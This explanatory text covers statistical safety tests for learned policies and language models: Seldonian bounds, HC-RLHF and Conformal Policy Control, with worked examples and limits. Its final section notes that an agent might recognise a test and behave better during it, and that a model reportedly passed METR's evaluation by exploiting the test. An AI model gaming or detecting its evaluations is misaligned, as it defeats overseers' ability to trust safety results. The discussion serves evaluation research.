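A common bound comes from Student's t-test:

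upper bound = average + t × s/√m

Here m is the number of test results, s is their standard deviation, and t depends on δ. For a large sample and a δ of 10%, t is about 1.28. Suppose a candidate's answers have an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 0. With 1,000 test answers, the bound is about 0.1, so the candidate fails. With 4,000 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is about −0.1, so it passes. A rejection can therefore mean that the candidate is unsafe or only that the tester has too little data.

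The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is roughly true of large samples unless the harm is rare. If the robot has no collisions on its first two test days, the standard deviation and the bound are both zero, so the robot passes any limit. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, but it is much too conservative. It would require 14,979 days without a collision to show a risk below 1%, compared with 299 for the exact calculation. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use approximate bounds such as the t-test "quasi-Seldonian", and recommend that researchers state the assumptions behind them.

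One experiment used a simulator to adjust how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals. A new policy was acceptable if it did not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the existing policy. An ordinary learning algorithm often returned policies that failed this standard, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The version with the safety test never returned a failing policy in 200 trials, and it could find improvements after three to six months of data.

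Users of the framework need a fallback, such as a patient's current treatment, for when the algorithm finds no solution. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit tasks without one.

The tolerance δ limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe policy, not the share of returned policies that are unsafe. Suppose δ is 5%, and 90% of a developer's candidates are unsafe and have a 5% chance of passing, while the other 10% are safe and have a 55% chance. Then 4.5% of all candidates are unsafe and pass, which is within the tolerance, and 5.5% are safe and pass. But 45% of the policies the procedure returns are unsafe. A pass is stronger evidence of safety when the training method usually produces safe policies.

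Trying again after a rejection has a similar effect. If a developer trains new candidates that all narrowly miss the threshold, and tests each on new data with a δ of 10%, the chance that at least one passes within ten attempts is 65%. Reusing the old test data is no better, because the developer then learns which candidates suit that particular test.

### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts from Safe RLHF, which maximises a learned helpfulness score while limiting the average of a learned cost. It changes the limit during training to

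average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

where τ is the threshold. The added term makes training aim for a margin, so that the finished model is likely to pass the test. K combines an allowance for the small batch of answers at each training step with another for the size of the later test. After training, the model answers prompts that the developers held back, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm returns the model only if the upper bound from the t-test is low enough.

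To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with τ set to 0 and δ to 10%. In each trial, they trained a model based on Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples drawn by resampling. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the threshold on a large separate dataset.

Thirty trials without an unsafe result are just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the procedure returns an unsafe model less than 10% of the time. This assumes the trials are independent, which is only approximately true when the data are resampled. Since the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe ones. The margin used in training may be the only reason no trial returned an unsafe model.

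A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at stricter thresholds, using LLaMA3.2-3B, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 samples for the safety test:

| Threshold on average cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe |
| −4 | Safe | Safe |
| −7 | Safe | Safe |
| −9 | Unsafe | Safe |
| −12 | Unsafe | Safe |

Each result comes from one trial, which Chittepu and colleagues say is too few to estimate failure rates. The printed algorithm also compares the upper bound with 0 instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ is 0, but when τ is −12 it would accept models far above the limit. The paper's definition of the constraint subtracts τ correctly, so the mistake may only be in the printed version of the algorithm.

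The extra caution did not make the models less helpful. GPT-4 compared answers from the two LLaMA models to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF more helpful on 30. It judged HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF less harmful on 29, though this difference could be due to chance. Chittepu and colleagues evaluated a third model, Qwen2.5-3B, using only the learned scores, and HC-RLHF again did better.

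### Holding a new policy close to a trusted one

When a Seldonian test rejects a policy, the developer has to go back to the old one or train again. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use part of what the new policy has learned. The method works regardless of who trained the new policy or how, but it needs an older policy whose risk is known to be acceptable, data from that policy, and the probability that each policy gives to every action.

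The method lets the new policy choose an action at most β times as often as the old policy does, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ min(optimised policy, β × trusted policy)

Take the experienced drivers from earlier as the trusted policy and suppose that another company has trained a robot to take route C on 80% of days and routes A and B on 10% each:

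| β | A | B | C | Mean parcels | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as the drivers) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6.74 | 0.92% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 7.28 | 1.48% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.80 | 2.07% |
| 8 or more (same as the new policy) | 10% | 10% | 80% | 9.62 | 4.12% |

The operator doesn't know the risks in the last column, so it has to estimate them from the drivers' records. At a β of 0.5, the robot takes C twice as often as the drivers did, so each recorded day on C counts double, while each day on A counts as two thirds of a day. The method then adds one imaginary day with a collision and gives it the largest weight that any day could have. The method starts with the safest value of β and raises β until the estimate exceeds the limit.

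With a 2% limit and 1,000 recorded days that reflect the true risks, it would stop at a β of about 0.7. The robot would then take C on 26% of days and average 7.5 parcels with a 1.7% risk. To follow these probabilities, the robot can draw a route from the new policy. It would always accept A or B, accept C about one time in eleven, and draw again after each rejection.

The imaginary collision and the upward search guard against the selection problem described above. If an operator simply estimated the risk of every β and took the highest one that looked safe, the choice would favour values whose risk the data happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues prove that their method instead keeps the expected loss within

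α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where α is the limit and B is the largest possible loss. ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single observation. If replacing one recorded day with another typically changes β by 1%, a 2% limit on collisions guarantees a risk of only about 3%. The proof also assumes exact weights, which would take too long to compute over several rounds of updates, so the experiments use approximations.

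### Certifying or regulating

Conformal Policy Control limits the average risk over all the data sets that the operator might have collected, whereas a Seldonian test limits the chance of ending up with a policy that exceeds the threshold. Suppose that nine data sets out of ten would lead to a policy with a 1% risk, and the tenth to one with an 11% risk. The average risk is 2%, which meets a 2% limit under Conformal Policy Control. A Seldonian algorithm with a δ of 5% would not be allowed to behave this way, because the policy has a 10% chance of exceeding the limit.

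The Seldonian guarantee limits the chance of returning an unacceptable policy, but not the average risk across the policies an algorithm might return. An algorithm could return a policy with a 2% risk on 95% of data sets and one with a 50% risk on the rest. It would satisfy a 2% risk limit with a δ of 5%, although its average risk is 4.4%. An operator who runs thousands of similar deployments may care most about the average, while a hospital choosing one policy probably cares more about the chance of a bad choice.

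Prinster and colleagues also distinguish certifying a policy from regulating it. A Seldonian test passes or rejects the policy an algorithm produces, while their method changes how a policy behaves until its estimated risk is acceptable. Unlike a shield, which checks the risk of each action as the agent runs, their method still allows dangerous actions, but less often.

In tests on choosing training data for a predictor, using three data sets on robot arms, aircraft wings and health care, the method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while the predictor improved. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols as a stand-in for designing proteins. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. The method kept violations near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model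 wasted fewer attempts. On an artificial search problem, the method kept the violation rate well below a 40% limit, which a standard method exceeded.

A fourth experiment, on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, tested a related method that sets a confidence threshold for keeping or deleting individual claims. The share of false claims among those the method kept stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

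The policy experiments used limits far looser than anyone would accept for injuries, and a violation meant only an unusable choice. At a limit of 0.1%, the operator would need at least 1,000 observations to keep the imaginary failure alone from using up the whole allowance, and more if the new policy differed much from the old one.

### Where a pass can mislead

All these methods take the measure of harm as given. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not cover harms that the user never considered. For example, a robot can pass a collision test but still block fire exits on its route.

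HC-RLHF depends on a learned cost model, and more test data only makes the average of that model's scores more precise. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues used only comparisons, without these terms. Comparisons don't determine where zero is, so a threshold of 0 has no fixed meaning in their experiments. Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that learned scores also get less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of answers.

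The tests also assume that the agent will face the same conditions in use as in testing. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a disguised request for dangerous instructions, and a model gives a harmful answer to half of these and to nothing else. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.05%, so it would easily pass a 1% limit. If users discover the disguise and such requests rise to 5% of prompts, the rate becomes 2.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues warn that this kind of adaptation threatens their guarantee. The simulated delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues tested in 2025 showed the same weakness when it started near an obstacle. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they occur.

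A test can miss rare failures even if it matches real use perfectly. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 times, a test with 4,000 prompts has a 96% chance of missing it. A service that uses the model to give a million answers a day would produce about ten disastrous ones daily. The t-test doesn't account for disastrous answers that aren't in the sample. A limit on the whole distribution of costs, like the one in the 2026 method mentioned earlier, helps with severe failures that appear in the data, but no calculation can recover failures missing from it.

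The calculation behind the 299 episodes assumes that the agent fails as often in the test as in use. If the agent can recognise a test and behaves better during it, running more episodes doesn't help. It could pass three million and still fail on its first day in use. A capable agent may also pass by exploiting the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation.

Testers can make a test harder for an agent to recognise by replaying inputs from ordinary use, such as users' prompts. This works best when the agent's answers don't affect later inputs. An agent that carries out a long task changes its surroundings with every action, and old records can't show how those surroundings would have responded. The tester then needs a simulation, which the agent might recognise, or a trial in the real world, where a failure does real harm.
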